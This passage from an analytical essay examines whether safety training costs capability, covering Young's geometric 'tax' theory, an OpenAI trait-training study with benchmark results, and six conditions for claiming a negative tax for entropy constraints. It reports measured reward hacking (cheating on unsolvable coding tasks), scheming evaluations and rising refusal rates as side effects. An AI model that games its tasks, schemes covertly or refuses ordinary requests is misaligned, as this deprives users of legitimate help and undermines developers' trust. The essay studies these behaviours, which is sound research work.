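Young defines the tax rate as the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the capability directions. With one capability, this is cos² α, where α is the angle between the two directions, and it equals 0.25 at both 60 and 120 degrees. Because squaring removes the sign, the rate can be the same whether a safety measure helps capability or harms it. Young describes an angle of zero as the case in which any safety gain reduces capability, but under the formula safety and capability rise together at zero, and the greatest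 loss of capability is at 180 degrees. A separate result in the paper, labeled "Negative tax", keeps the sign and shows that an improvement in capability can contribute to safety when the two directions point partly the same way.

Young also predicts how the tax changes with scale. Part of the overlap between safety and capability arises only because a model has to fit many features into limited space. This part shrinks as models get larger, as long as the number of capabilities grows more slowly than the space. The rest comes from the tasks themselves, so a larger model would not remove it. For instance, persuasive and manipulative writing may draw on the same understanding of the reader.

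The theory rests on strong assumptions. It covers small changes near the original model, averages over inputs, and assumes that the developers have identified the right safety direction. The CoinRun agents show how much that last assumption matters. Young has not tested the predictions and notes that the existing findings they fit would also fit other theories. The theory applies less directly to an entropy minimum, which restricts the spread of a policy's outputs and need not correspond to any single direction inside the model.

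### Training on beneficial traits

The best recent candidate for a negative tax comes from OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues wrote descriptions of fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. They generated realistic conversations that test these traits and used them to replace 5% of the data in a standard reinforcement-learning run. The control model trained for the same amount of computing time on standard data alone.

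The model with trait training did better on 44 of 53 evaluations of alignment and benefit to users, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After correcting for multiple tests, 30 of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. In another run, the trait conversations covered only health, and the model still improved on unrelated problems. Its score for avoiding cheating on programming tasks that cannot be solved honestly rose from 13.6% to 40.0%.

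Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested capabilities:

| Test | Standard training | With trait training | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 76.2% | +4.7 (2.2 to 7.1) |
| HMMT (competition math) | 66.2% | 71.0% | +4.8 (−1.1 to 10.7) |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4% | 30.5% | +7.1 (4.8 to 9.4) |
| Instruction following | 16.4% | 17.6% | +1.2 (−3.5 to 5.9) |

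The gains in science and software engineering are clear, but the other two could be chance. Jagadeesh and colleagues conclude only that they found no evidence of lost capability. That caution is sensible because they compared against one standard mix of data. Replacing the same 5% with data chosen only for capability might have raised these scores further.

The cause of the capability gains is also uncertain. A third model, trained on the same conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness, did not improve significantly on ten representative alignment and health evaluations. This is good evidence that the trait reward caused the safety gains. But Jagadeesh and colleagues give no capability scores for this model, so the gains in science and programming could have come from the conversations themselves.

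One drawback of trait training was that refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7% of everyday requests and from 13.2% to 23.9% of prompts in the alignment evaluations. Refusals don't explain most of the improvement, since scores also rose on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only prompts that neither model refused. But on the test for scheming (covertly pursuing goals the developers didn't intend), the gain almost vanished for those prompts, with the two models scoring 54.9% and 55.1%.

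Other safety training has lowered capability. Young cites Huang and colleagues (2025) as finding that safety alignment harms reasoning more than other skills in reasoning models. Young also describes a method by Niu and colleagues (2026) that confines safety training to changes with little effect on capability, which kept losses below 1% on most benchmarks, but not in math and coding. Together with Anthropic's finding that small models lost capability and large ones did not, these results suggest that whether safety training raises or lowers capability depends on the method, the model and the skill. A gain from training on beneficial traits is therefore not evidence that an entropy minimum would also produce a gain.

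### Conditions for claiming a negative tax

A claim that an entropy minimum has a negative alignment tax should meet six conditions.

1. **It names its baseline.** A gain over a developer's usual settings is a fact about that developer. To claim that safety and performance don't conflict, researchers should compare the constrained agent with an unconstrained one that received equal tuning, including the freedom to use as much entropy as it likes. If the claim is that the safety motive led to the discovery, they should give evidence of what developers would have deployed otherwise.
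2. **Performance rises on new levels under the deployment action rule.** A smaller generalization gap isn't enough, and neither is a greedy score if the safety case depends on sampling.
3. **Researchers measure safety directly.** They should test the property that the constraint is meant to provide, in situations where a safe agent and an unsafe one behave differently. For a flawed reward, this could mean measuring how often the agent exploits a known error. For a possible wrong goal, it could mean moving the coin.
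4. **The same setting provides both benefits.** In the invented example, developers whose safety case needs 1.4 nats cannot claim the gain measured at 1.0.
5. **A control isolates the cause.** OpenAI's third model, with the same conversations and a different reward, is a good pattern to follow. For entropy, the controls would include other regularizers and an unconstrained agent with randomness added only at test time.
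6. **The accounting includes the other costs.** These include tuning runs, delays, refusals and rare disasters that an average return can hide. Developers should also repeat the comparison when the training levels or the agent change, because a constraint that costs nothing today may bind later.
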